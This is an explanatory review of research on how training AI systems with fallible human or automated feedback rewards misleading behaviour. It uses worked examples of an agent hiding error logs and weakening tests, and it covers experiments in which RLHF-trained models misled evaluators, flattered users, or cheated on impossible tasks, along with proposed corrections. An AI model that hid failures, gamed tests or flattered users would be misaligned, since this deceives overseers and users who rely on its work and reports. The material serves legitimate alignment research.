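With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, or about 83%, so an evaluator who is 80% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure will still train the agent to hide failures. An evaluator who minds hidden failures more needs less suspicion to prevent this, and with r = 15 the threshold falls to 25%.

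The table shows the values of the three policies when p = 0.5, h = 0.5 and r = 1.

| After installing the drivers | True value J | Apparent value J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The best policy logs errors, but training selects one that hides them. This is deceptive inflation, because the evaluator overestimates the value of the hiding policy by 1.5 on average and judges the logging policy correctly. The hiding policy's true value is only 0.5 lower, since hiding an error doesn't change whether the installation works.

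More suspicion fixes the problem in this case. With h = 0.9, the silent log looks worth −4.4, less than a logged failure, so training selects the logging policy.

Suspicion doesn't help when CUDA is unlikely to install. If p is below 1/3, the expected harm from a failed attempt outweighs the expected benefit, and the agent should stop after the drivers. But as long as success is possible, trying to install CUDA with errors hidden looks better to the evaluator than stopping, because a failed attempt leaves the same log as stopping and a successful one is visible. No value of h therefore leads ordinary RLHF to the right policy.

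Suppose p = 0.1, with h = 0.9 and r = 1 as before. Stopping is worth 1 but looks worth −4.4 to the evaluator. An attempt with normal logging is worth −2.5 and looks worth the same, while an attempt with errors hidden looks worth −2.86. Training therefore selects the attempt with normal logging. This is overjustification, because the agent gives up 3.5 of true value to avoid being mistaken for one that hid a failure.

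### An agent that logs too much

In the second example, the agent installs Python and can then choose to install the numerical library NumPy. Normal logging records only errors, so a successful installation of NumPy leaves no message. The agent can turn on verbose logging, which records successes too but produces a long log that the evaluator would rather not read.

If we count reward only after Python is installed, stopping earns 0, a failed attempt earns −1, and a success earns 5 with normal logging or 5 − r with verbose logging, where r is now the penalty for the long log. An attempt succeeds with probability p.

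A silent log now means either that NumPy installed quietly or that the agent never tried. Let d be the probability that the evaluator gives to the quiet success. The silent log then looks worth 5d, and the apparent values of the three policies are

stop: 5d

install with normal logging: p × 5d − (1 − p)

install with verbose logging: p × (5 − r) − (1 − p) = p(6 − r) − 1.

Normal logging can't look best if there is any chance of failure, because stopping produces the same silence without the risk of an error message. The choice is therefore between stopping and verbose logging, and training selects stopping when

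d > (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5.

With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the threshold is 0.3. The table compares a trusting evaluator with a sceptical one.

| After installing Python | True value J | J_obs, trusting (d = 0.9) | J_obs, sceptical (d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install NumPy, normal logging | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy, verbose logging | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The trusting evaluator trains an agent that never installs NumPy but gets credit for installing it, while the sceptical evaluator trains one that installs it but loses 0.5 in true value by proving that it did. No evaluator at either of these levels of trust, or at any level in between, ends up with an agent that installs NumPy quietly.

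The trusting evaluator's agent shows deceptive inflation. It also meets the formal definition of overjustification, because the evaluator slightly underestimates the quiet installer, by 0.25 on average, and never underestimates an agent that does nothing. The definition covers more than the name suggests, since few people would describe skipping the work as justifying it.

Lang and colleagues checked the thresholds by training reward models on the choice probabilities of a simulated evaluator and computing the best policy for each. In the first example, the agent's behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicted. In the second, the agent kept using verbose logging in four settings where the formula predicted it would stop. One possible reason is that the reward model gave each state a single score, and no set of such scores reproduces G_obs exactly in that example. These simulations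 confirm the algebra, but they had no human evaluators, so they can't show how people respond to a silent log.

### How much depends on the evaluator

Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator averages the return over every trajectory that could explain an observation. Nobody does this for a system with thousands of lines of logs. They acknowledge that people are more likely to form beliefs about a few features, such as whether the program works.

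A different way of choosing wouldn't always help. In an adaptation of one of their examples, outcomes A, B and C are worth 1, 0 and 2. B and C look the same to the evaluator, and an attempt at C ends in A one time in ten. The best policy is to attempt C, which is worth 1.9 on average, but the evaluator must give B and C the same score. If that score is higher than A's, the agent does best by attempting B, which always produces the high-scoring observation. If it is lower, the agent does best by choosing A. If the scores are equal, the agent has no reason to prefer C. As with Mahran's lemma, the limit comes from what the evaluator can distinguish, whatever rule they apply.

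The incentive to manage appearances also extends to things the agent didn't cause. For example, an agent may sometimes start work on a machine that is already badly damaged. If a useful repair would reveal the damage, and the evaluator gives a low rating to any session with a damaged machine, the agent can score higher by skipping the repair. Lang and colleagues prove that ordinary RLHF can favour hiding bad luck in this way, and can also favour revealing good luck even when doing so makes the outcome worse.

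### Random observations and limited data

The derivation of G_obs fails if the same trajectory can produce different observations, as when an AI system writes a new summary each time. Suppose a trajectory produces a summary valued at 4 half the time and one valued at 0 otherwise, while the alternative always looks worth 0. The average difference in apparent value is 2. With β = 1, the evaluator prefers the first trajectory 98.2% of the time after seeing the summary valued at 4 and 50% of the time after seeing the other, or 74.1% overall. Fitting ordinary RLHF to that overall rate would give a reward difference of only 1.05. Training would still reward trajectories for how they look, but the learned reward would no longer be the average that the theorem uses.

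A more important simplification is that observations depend only on the state of the environment, and not directly on what the agent does. Lang and colleagues deliberately exclude cases where an AI system tells people about its own results, such as an asset manager that reports gains while the assets are losing value. The reviewers in the Oxford and SaferAI analysis face a similar case, because they read the agent's own account. An agent could find it easier to look good by giving a false account than by hiding an error message, so the problem may be worse for these reviewers than the model implies. However, a reviewer can check an agent's claims or give them less weight.

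The result also assumes unlimited comparisons and a training process that finds the policy with the highest score. Real training uses a limited set of comparisons, and developers often penalise a system for moving too far from its starting behaviour. An agent that never discards an error message during training won't get a reward for doing so. The theorem therefore describes the behaviour that training favours, and a particular system may show much less of it.

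### When the evaluator knows the policy

In the model, the evaluator's belief stays the same while training changes the policy. This matters because an ideal evaluator whose beliefs changed with the policy would not be misled on average. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J for an evaluator who knows the exact policy, knows how the environment behaves and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule.

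This is because averaging the expected return given each possible observation, weighted by how often each observation occurs, gives the overall expected return. An evaluator who knew the policy but saw no observations could still rate it correctly by calculating its expected return directly.

In the CUDA example, with p = 0.5 and r = 1, suppose the evaluator knows that the agent always tries to install CUDA and hides any errors. A silent log must then come from a hidden failure, so h = 1 and the evaluator values it at −5. The policy's apparent value is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, which equals its true value, and hiding errors no longer looks better than logging them.

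This evaluator can still misjudge individual trajectories. Suppose the agent stops half the time and otherwise tries to install CUDA with errors hidden. Half of all runs end in a silent log because the agent stopped, and a quarter because it hid a failure, so one in three silent logs comes from a hidden failure. The evaluator therefore gives a silent log a value of −1, which is 4 too high for each hidden failure and 2 too low for each decision to stop. These errors cancel on average because stopping is twice as common as a hidden failure.

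An evaluator who knows how the agent used to behave can still misjudge how it behaves now. In the NumPy example, suppose the agent at first always tries to install NumPy with normal logging. An evaluator who knows this is right to treat a silent log as a success, so d = 1 and the evaluator values a silent log at 5. But training on that belief favours an agent that stops after installing Python. That agent's logs are all silent, and an evaluator who hasn't updated the belief will count each one as a success.

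An evaluator who compared many logs might notice, for example, that half the attempts to install NumPy used to end in an error message and now none do. Either the installer has improved or the agent has stopped trying to install NumPy. To find out which, the evaluator would have to check whether NumPy is on a machine.

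## What can be recovered by modelling the evaluator's beliefs

Mistaken feedback can still contain accurate information about what the evaluator wants. The people who praised the simulated robot hand for a grasp that never happened did value grasping. Lang and Forré propose attributing such feedback to the event the evaluator believed had happened, so that training would reward real grasps.

A human belief model describes what the evaluator believes happened, given what they saw. Ordinary RLHF already contains a crude one, because it treats the evaluator as having seen and understood everything. Lang and colleagues worked out how much a developer could learn with an accurate one.

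Their correction changes how the developer fits the reward model. Ordinary RLHF compares the scores of the two trajectories that occurred. For each observation, the corrected method averages the scores of every trajectory the evaluator considers possible, weighted by the evaluator's probabilities, and then compares these averages. In the CUDA example, an evaluator with h = 0.5 thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a decision to stop or a hidden failure. The log's score is then the average of the scores for stopping and for a hidden failure, whichever happened.

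### The ambiguity that remains

The evaluator's beliefs form a matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. Each entry is the probability the evaluator assigns to that trajectory after that observation. Multiplying B by a list of returns G gives the apparent value of every observation.

Some changes to the returns average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, so they leave all the apparent values the same. The set of these changes is the kernel of B, ker B. Another matrix, Γ, adds up the rewards for individual states along each trajectory to give the returns. The image of Γ, im Γ, is the set of return functions that state rewards can produce.

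Theorem 5.2 says that a return function G̃ predicts the same choices as the true one, G, for every pair of observations, if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where c is a constant and G′ belongs to both ker B and im Γ.

Lang and colleagues call the set of possible G′ the ambiguity and write it as ker B ∩ im Γ. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, but G′ can.

The theorem follows from the choice formula, because two return functions that predict the same choices must give every observation the same value, up to a constant. After subtracting that constant, the difference between them averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, so it is in ker B. It is also in im Γ, because both return functions come from state rewards.

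Suppose an evaluator tells a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent can fix it, weaken the test that detects it, or leave the code alone and report failure. The evaluator sees only a passing test or a failure report, and thinks a passing test has a 75% chance of being due to a real fix. The matrix B is then:

| Evaluator sees | Bug fixed | Test weakened | Failure reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing test | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
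| Failure report | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each outcome here is a single state, so any list of returns is possible and the ambiguity is the whole of ker B. It contains every change of the form (−t, 3t, 0), because 0.75 × (−t) + 0.25 × 3t = 0. Setting t to 4 gives an alternative that fits the feedback perfectly:

| | Bug fixed | Test weakened | Failure reported | Value of passing test | Value of failure report |
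|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True returns | 4 | −4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Alternative returns | 0 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With β = 1, both lists predict that the evaluator will prefer a passing test to a failure report 73% of the time. But an agent trained on the true returns fixes the bug, and one trained on the alternative weakens the test. More comparisons of the same kind would never show which list is right.

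A different kind of observation would force t to be zero. If the evaluator sometimes inspected the code and recognised a real fix, the matrix would gain the row (1, 0, 0). Lang and colleagues mention combining full observations, which take more resources, with partial ones as an alternative to modelling the evaluator's beliefs.

An accurate belief model can even make the result worse. Suppose the agent was told not to touch the code, so the evaluator values reporting failure at 1 and both fixing the bug and weakening the test at 0. Ordinary RLHF learns these values correctly, since a passing test is worth 0 whatever caused it. The corrected method might instead infer returns of −1 for fixing the bug, 3 for weakening the test and 1 for reporting failure. These fit the feedback equally well, but an agent trained on them would learn to weaken the test. The developer therefore needs another way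 to choose among the return functions that fit the feedback, which Lang and colleagues leave to future work.

### When the ambiguity disappears

The restriction to im Γ can remove the ambiguity, as it does in the NumPy example. A silent log there can mean either that NumPy installed quietly or that the agent stopped after installing Python. The other logs help to separate the two. If the agent tries to install NumPy before Python, the attempt fails, and comparing that log with an empty one shows how much the evaluator minds a failure. A failure is equally bad after Python is installed, so the developer can work out the value of stopping there, which is 0 on the scale used earlier.

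Dividing the value an evaluator gives a silent log by d gives the value of a quiet success. The trusting evaluator, with d = 0.9, values the log at 4.5, which gives 4.5 / 0.9 = 5. The sceptical evaluator, with d = 0.1, values the same log at 0.5, which gives 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The corrected method therefore recovers the same value for both evaluators, even though they disagree about what happened.

Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example. A successful installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors, so the feedback determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. The true value of each is 11. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, values of 1 for a success with normal logging and 21 for a success with errors hidden would fit the feedback just as well, and training on those values would teach the agent to hide errors.

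Random errors in what the evaluator sees are sometimes easier to correct than missing information. Lang and colleagues give an example with two actions, worth −1 and 2. The evaluator sees the correct action two-thirds of the time and the other action the rest of the time, and knows these odds. The evaluator therefore values seeing the first action at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0, and seeing the second at 1/3 × (−1) + 2/3 × 2 = 1. These two equations have only one solution, so the developer can recover the original values, up to a constant. This works even if the developer doesn't know what the evaluator saw on each occasion.

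### Testing the correction

Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with the corrected method in four settings of the CUDA and NumPy examples. Both methods learned from a simulated evaluator's choice probabilities for 28 pairs of trajectories, and the corrected method also had the evaluator's exact beliefs. In each setting, all ten training runs led to the same policy. The table shows what each agent did after the first installation and, in brackets, how much true value it lost compared with the best policy.

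| Setting | Ordinary RLHF | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, h = 0.5 | Hides errors (0.5) | Hides errors (0.5) |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, h = 0.9 | Installs with normal logging (3.5) | Stops (0) |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, d = 0.9 | Stops (2) | Installs with normal logging (0) |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, d = 0.1 | Installs with verbose logging (0.5) | Installs with normal logging (0) |

The corrected method found the best policy in three of the four settings, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. The theory guarantees success only in the two NumPy settings. The ambiguity in the CUDA example explains the one failure, which was in a CUDA setting. The other CUDA setting had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the method's success there to luck.

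The correction doesn't change what the evaluator believes. In the CUDA setting where the corrected agent stops, the evaluator still underestimates it by 5.4 and, if asked, would usually prefer the agent that ordinary RLHF trained. A developer would therefore need a way to check that the correction had worked without relying on the evaluator's judgement.

### When the assumed beliefs are slightly wrong

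No developer would know an evaluator's beliefs exactly. Theorem 5.4 covers small errors in the assumed beliefs in cases with no ambiguity. If the assumed belief matrix is close enough to the true one, the error in the inferred returns is at most proportional to the error in the matrix. This also limits how much value the resulting policy can lose.

The limit can be loose, because it depends on how strongly each return affects the feedback. In the NumPy example with d = 0.9, a developer who assumed 0.85 would value a quiet success at 4.5 / 0.85, or about 5.3. The true value is 5, and the agent would still choose the best policy. With d = 0.1, a developer who assumed 0.15 would value a quiet success at 0.5 / 0.15, or about 3.3. Normal logging would then seem worth 1.2 and verbose logging 1.5, so the agent would go back to verbose logging. The assumed belief is off by 0.05 in both cases, but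 the error matters more for the sceptical evaluator (d = 0.1), who rarely attributes a silent log to a quiet success and so gives feedback that contains little information about the value of a quiet success.

### Beliefs about features

A matrix with a column for every possible trajectory would be impossible to write down for a real AI agent, and people don't think in terms of trajectories. Lang and Forré therefore replace beliefs about trajectories with beliefs about features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security vulnerability.

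A trajectory ξ has true feature strengths λ(ξ). After seeing an observation o, the evaluator believes that the feature strengths are ε(o). If R lists how much the evaluator values each feature, then

return of ξ = λ(ξ) · R

rating of o = ε(o) · R,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The developer uses the ratings and the believed features to find R, then applies R to the true features. The main theory assumes that evaluators can give their ratings as numbers, and an appendix deals with comparisons.

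A simplified version of one of the paper's examples has two features, vulnerability and validity. An evaluator gives a program a rating of 3, believing that it is valid and has no vulnerability, but it does have one. The believed features ε are therefore (0, 1), and the actual features λ are (1, 1). We can infer from the rating that validity is worth 3, but not what a vulnerability is worth, so even a return function that rewards vulnerabilities would fit the rating.

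The evaluator then sees another valid program, notices its vulnerability and rates it −7. The vulnerability must therefore be worth −10. The developer can correct the first program's rating from 3 to −7, even though the evaluator never noticed the vulnerability in that program.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the returns. A model is complete whenever the true features of every possible trajectory are linear combinations of the feature beliefs that the observations produce. In practice, evaluators must notice each kind of fault at least sometimes. Completeness is therefore a weaker requirement than accuracy, but it is not met if some faults are always beyond the evaluator's competence, unless the developer has other information about how much the evaluator minds them.

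The example also requires the developer to know that the first program had a vulnerability and that the evaluator missed it. The method can recover how much an evaluator cares about a fault, but something else has to detect the fault.

### Models that cover the evaluator's own

Developers don't have a list of the features an evaluator uses, but Lang and Forré show that they can use a different model if it covers the evaluator's true model. A model covers the true model if, for every set of feature values in the true model, it has a set that produces the same returns and ratings. If the covering model is also complete, any feature values in it that reproduce the evaluator's ratings give the correct returns (Theorem 3.2).

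In one example, a hand moves around a grid of four squares and should press a button in one of them. The evaluator sees the grid from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower one. The evaluator's features don't include the scene's orientation, so mirror-image arrangements count as the same. A model with a separate feature for every arrangement covers the evaluator's model, because it can give mirror images equal values.

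But this larger model can also give mirror-image arrangements unequal values. It could add 1 to the value of pressing in one arrangement and subtract 1 in its mirror image, and the two changes would cancel in every rating because the evaluator can't tell the arrangements apart. The developer can remove this ambiguity by requiring mirror images to have equal values. Covering models are easier to find than exact ones, but they always have at least as much ambiguity and sometimes more.

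### Building a belief model from an AI system

Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activations of a large AI model as the features. Other researchers have found that such models often represent human concepts linearly, so that a weighted sum of activations shows how strongly a concept is present. If this holds for everything the evaluator cares about, the developer doesn't need to identify the concepts one by one.

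The developer would run the AI model on what the evaluator saw and train a linear probe, a set of weights on the activations, to predict the evaluator's ratings. The developer would then apply the same probe to activations from the full trajectory and use the result as the reward. This requires activations that match the evaluator's beliefs during the first step and the truth during the second. Lang and Forré suggest three ways to get activations that match the evaluator's beliefs:

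- If the only problem is missing information, show the AI model exactly what the evaluator saw.
- If the evaluator also lacks competence, prompt or fine-tune the AI model to think like a typical human evaluator.
- Alternatively, use an earlier and less capable version of the AI model, which may have the same blind spots as the evaluator.

The first is close to ordinary RLHF and could be tried with existing methods. The main difference is that the reward model learns from the ratings with only what the evaluator saw as input, and gets full trajectories only later, when it scores the agent.

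Lang and Forré call the matching of beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal, and the evidence they cite is mixed. A prompt may change what a model writes without changing what it represents internally, and researchers have sometimes read the truth of a statement from a model's activations when the model's output was false. However, a model trained to predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments developed internal representations that also helped predict their brain activity. An earlier version of a model may also make different mistakes from a person, even if their overall accuracy is similar.

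The 2025 paper proves the results about complete and covering models but does not test the proposal. It suggests experimenting first with simulated evaluators whose features and beliefs the researchers know. The successes in the CUDA and NumPy settings don't count as evidence for the proposal, because Lang and colleagues supplied the beliefs themselves instead of inferring them from an AI model.

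### Asking the system what it knows

Another approach is to ask the AI system what happened. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video looks best. The raters can't follow the most complicated plans, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

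To predict the video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a part that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The developer would train the reporter on simple cases where people are confident of the answer, and hope that it would also answer honestly in cases that people can't judge.

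Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One, the "direct translator", converts the predictor's information into human terms. For instance, if the predictor represented what is at each point in space, the translator would use this to work out whether the diamond is in the vault. The other, the "human simulator", works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

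| Is the diamond still there? | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief takes it on camera | No | No | No |
| Training: someone clumsily covers the camera and takes it | No | No | No |
| Later use: undetectable tampering hides a theft | No | No | Yes |

The reporters differ only in the last row, and nobody can provide a reliable label for that case, so adding more training cases that people can judge wouldn't distinguish them.

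If some labels are wrong, training that rewards agreement with the labels would favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people label 1,000 training cases and get 10 of them wrong. The direct translator matches 990 labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 because it reproduces the mistakes.

This argument shows only that the training method could fail. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already modelled the situation. They look for counterexamples because they want a method that works even in the worst case. They don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than a capable system finds ways around them, though more cameras and more attentive evaluators would help.

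The human simulator is a failure here, but it is close to the model of the evaluator's beliefs that Lang and Forré want. Their proposal also needs the true features of each trajectory, which is the kind of information the direct translator would provide. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs therefore doesn't avoid the problem of getting accurate information out of an AI system.

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year on eliciting latent knowledge, either by moving towards a solution or by better understanding why the problem is hard. Lang and colleagues still described it as unsolved in 2024. Simply asking a model is unreliable, as the UK's AI Security Institute found in 2026 when it questioned models about their cheating on cybersecurity tests. The institute used ordinary questions, not a specially trained reporter.

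Methods that read a model's activations directly offer more encouraging evidence. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models that researchers trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes, especially on the middle layers, usually recovered the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. This shows that a model can keep accurate information that its answers don't reveal, and that a simple probe can sometimes find it. But the researchers had created the errors and had the correct answers to check the probes against. If tampering were undetectable, a developer would have no such answers, and a probe that had learned to predict human conclusions could pass every available check.

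## What happens when a system is trained on fallible judgement

If an evaluator wrongly accepts an output during a final check, the mistake affects only that output. During training, it also affects the system's later outputs, because the algorithm makes accepted outputs more likely. Errors that evaluators notice get no reward and become rarer, while those they miss become more common because they get the same reward as correct work. An error rate that developers measured before training can therefore be much too low for the trained system.

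### How approval can rise without better work

Suppose a system answers 1,000 hard questions and gets 100 of them right. Evaluators accept 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so they accept 90 correct answers and 270 wrong ones. The acceptance rate is 36%, and a quarter of the accepted answers are correct.

Now suppose training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that evaluators accept 60% of them, but doesn't make the system any better at the questions. Evaluators accept 90 correct answers and 540 wrong ones. Approval has risen to 63%, which would look like a large improvement to a developer who tracked only approval, but only about 14% of the accepted answers are correct.

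In general,

approval rate = c × a + (1 − c) × f,

where c is the share of answers that are correct, a is the share of correct answers that evaluators accept, and f is the false positive rate. One more percentage point of correct answers raises approval by a − f points, and one more point on the false positive rate raises it by 1 − c points. At the start of the example these are 0.6 and 0.9. Doubling the share of correct answers to 20% would have raised approval only to 42%. Once f has reached 60%, an extra point of correctness adds just 0.3.

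When the system is good at the task, with 90% of its answers correct and f at 30%, an extra point of correctness still adds 0.6 points, but an extra point on the false positive rate adds only 0.1. Making errors more convincing therefore adds the most on tasks that the system mostly fails. The result also depends on which change is easier to make, and for a small model, writing a better-sounding argument may be much easier than getting the answer right.

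Convincing errors can become more common in training without any plan to mislead. Suppose that, on questions a system can't answer, a quarter of its wrong answers sound convincing. Evaluators accept 90% of these and 10% of the rest, so the false positive rate is 30%. If the developer retrains the system to imitate its accepted answers, the ratio of convincing errors to other errors rises ninefold, from one to three to three to one, and the false positive rate rises to 70%. After a second round, the ratio is 27 to one and the false positive rate is 87%. Real training algorithms usually change the system in smaller steps, but in the same direction.

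Training can favour some kinds of wrong answer over others when evaluators' mistakes follow a pattern. If evaluators accepted 30% of wrong answers at random, training would not favour any kind. Patterned mistakes can lead to deceptive inflation, where a system makes its work look better than it is, when evaluators see only part of that work. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI-generated research to keep the errors that reviewers miss.

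### An experiment with human evaluators

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in people. Besides the programming task, they used a question-answering task in which a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Three to five people with no time limit had settled which answer was correct.

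The researchers hired 35 evaluators for the questions, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, and 10 computing and engineering students for the programs. The evaluators had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct verdicts, up to $9 for a program they judged correctly with full confidence. The researchers had already dismissed trial participants who were careless or agreed blindly with the model.

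For question answering, the researchers trained models against two reward models. The "task-specific" one imitated people's judgements of arguments about this kind of question. The "general" one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots. For programming, the reward came from the pair of simple tests that stood in for human ratings. Evaluators then judged the models' outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had produced them.

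| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so the rise can't be due to the trained model failing different questions. With the task-specific reward, evaluators of the trained model did worse than chance.

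Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more errors when judging the trained model's output, so a few gullible evaluators don't account for the result. Nor did evaluators put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

According to the evaluators' comments, the model before RLHF sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it made up was more believable. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented.

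The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on tests. In one case, the earlier program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the later one passed only 26.8%. The evaluator could easily find the fault in the earlier program, but the later one passed every test the evaluator wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge their outputs on 160 of the questions. These models became more accurate, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the misleading outputs came more from flaws in the reward than from reinforcement learning itself.

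Probing a model's activations identified flawed programs almost perfectly when researchers had deliberately trained the model to write them, but did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. The successful probes in the "Bob" experiments also involved errors that researchers had created on purpose. Probing may have failed on the RLHF-trained model because a small model that can't solve a problem has no internal sign that its solution is wrong.

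### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, initially intended to build on this experiment. They reran the question-answering task with the general reward model and at first got a similar result, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter, either always A or always B, in about 98% of its answers. This made them suspicious, so they went through the code.

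The software cut each story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. For about 86–88% of the questions, GPT-4o judged that the shortened story did not contain enough to determine the answer. GPT-4o chose the right answer at least 92% of the time when given the whole story, so its assessment is probably a fair guide. The reward model received none of the story and scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers.

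A model in this position can't do much better than guess, and the reward model can't detect wrong guesses. The only remaining way to earn more reward is to write arguments that sound right. In the formula above, c stays near 50% and only the acceptance rates can change.

For the corrected run, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before giving its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% while the reward rose too. (A training curve in the appendix runs from 36% to 70%.)

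They then cut the text again but kept the newer model and the reasoning step. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so having the full story clearly made a large difference to what the model could learn. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. Their summary attributes that pattern entirely to the missing text, which this run doesn't support. The newer model or the reasoning step must also have mattered, and they did not test those two separately.

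Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's definition of reward hacking is also narrower than the effect Wen and colleagues reported, in which approval rose and correctness hardly changed. A model whose arguments become more persuasive while its accuracy stays at chance would not meet the definition, but it could still mislead people. Only a study with human evaluators could show whether that happened, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

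They also did not repeat the experiment with the task-specific reward model, which was missing the same information. For programming, they inspected the data but did not do a full training run. The software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. They would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

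### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues replied that popular reinforcement learning software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They had left the story out of the reward model's input to imitate an evaluator who has no time to check a long article. They also pointed to earlier debate experiments in which the judges could not read the whole text. They still describe the misleading behaviour as unintended, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

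The point about time is somewhat convincing, because someone reading at 250 words a minute would get through about a fifth of a typical passage in three minutes. But that person could still look up a quotation or search for a name, and the study's own evaluators had the passage to search. According to Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, the judges in the debate experiments also had other information that this reward model lacked. The reply about long inputs is less convincing, because a developer who wanted correct answers would normally make sure the model had access to the material. The paper did not mention either restriction.

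Neither side disputes that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. They also agree on what the code did, but not on whether it resembles ordinary practice. Nobody has contradicted the measurements showing that people accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models. The 24-point rise on the questions is a poor estimate of what a well-run training process would produce, but the criticism weakens the programming result less.

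### Flattery and user feedback

In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update, trained partly on users' clicks, that flattered users. This evidence comes from a commercial product, so the doubts about laboratory shortcuts don't apply to it. But the release was not a controlled experiment, so nobody can say how much of the flattery came from the clicks and how much from OpenAI's other changes.

The feedback was also of a different kind. The evaluators in the experiment were paid to find the correct answer and got it wrong. A user who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering reply may be accurately reporting that they liked it, and the error is to treat that click as a sign that the reply was good for them. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll make a similar distinction between users and paid annotators, and accept that training on user feedback has misled people in practice.

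Flattery is also easier to notice than a wrong figure in a technical report. Once developers know about such a fault, they can test for it and train against it. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 had improved substantially on sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. Developers cannot do the same for errors that neither they nor users can recognise.

### When a program gives the grade

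Developers now also train models on large numbers of tasks that a program grades, for example by running tests on code. Fatigue and a confident tone don't affect the program's grades, but it checks only what its author thought to check. If a test has a loophole, a trick that exploits it will pass every time, so training can reinforce that trick faster than one that fools human evaluators only some of the time.

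Loopholes in tests are often easier to fix than evaluators' blind spots. A programmer who reads the code can usually see that a model has copied the expected answer into its solution, and can change the test, but an evaluator who lacks the knowledge to spot an error can't make up for that by looking again.

But the two kinds of error can combine. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, the model was trained only against automatic tests. Some of its incorrect programs still passed all of the three to five tests that evaluators wrote themselves, which the model had never encountered. An output that exploits a weak automatic check may also get past people who check in a similar way.

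Impossible tasks provide a simple measure of this kind of cheating, because a model can pass them only by exploiting the check. Anthropic tested two models on such tasks, with and without an instruction not to cheat. The table shows how often each model cheated. The results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarised in *Reward Hacking*.

| Impossible task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
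|---|---|---|
| Coding, no instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer, no instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less in every row, but it still cheated in a fifth of the coding tests when told not to. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. They are relevant to training, though, because large collections of automatically graded tasks contain some that are impossible by mistake.

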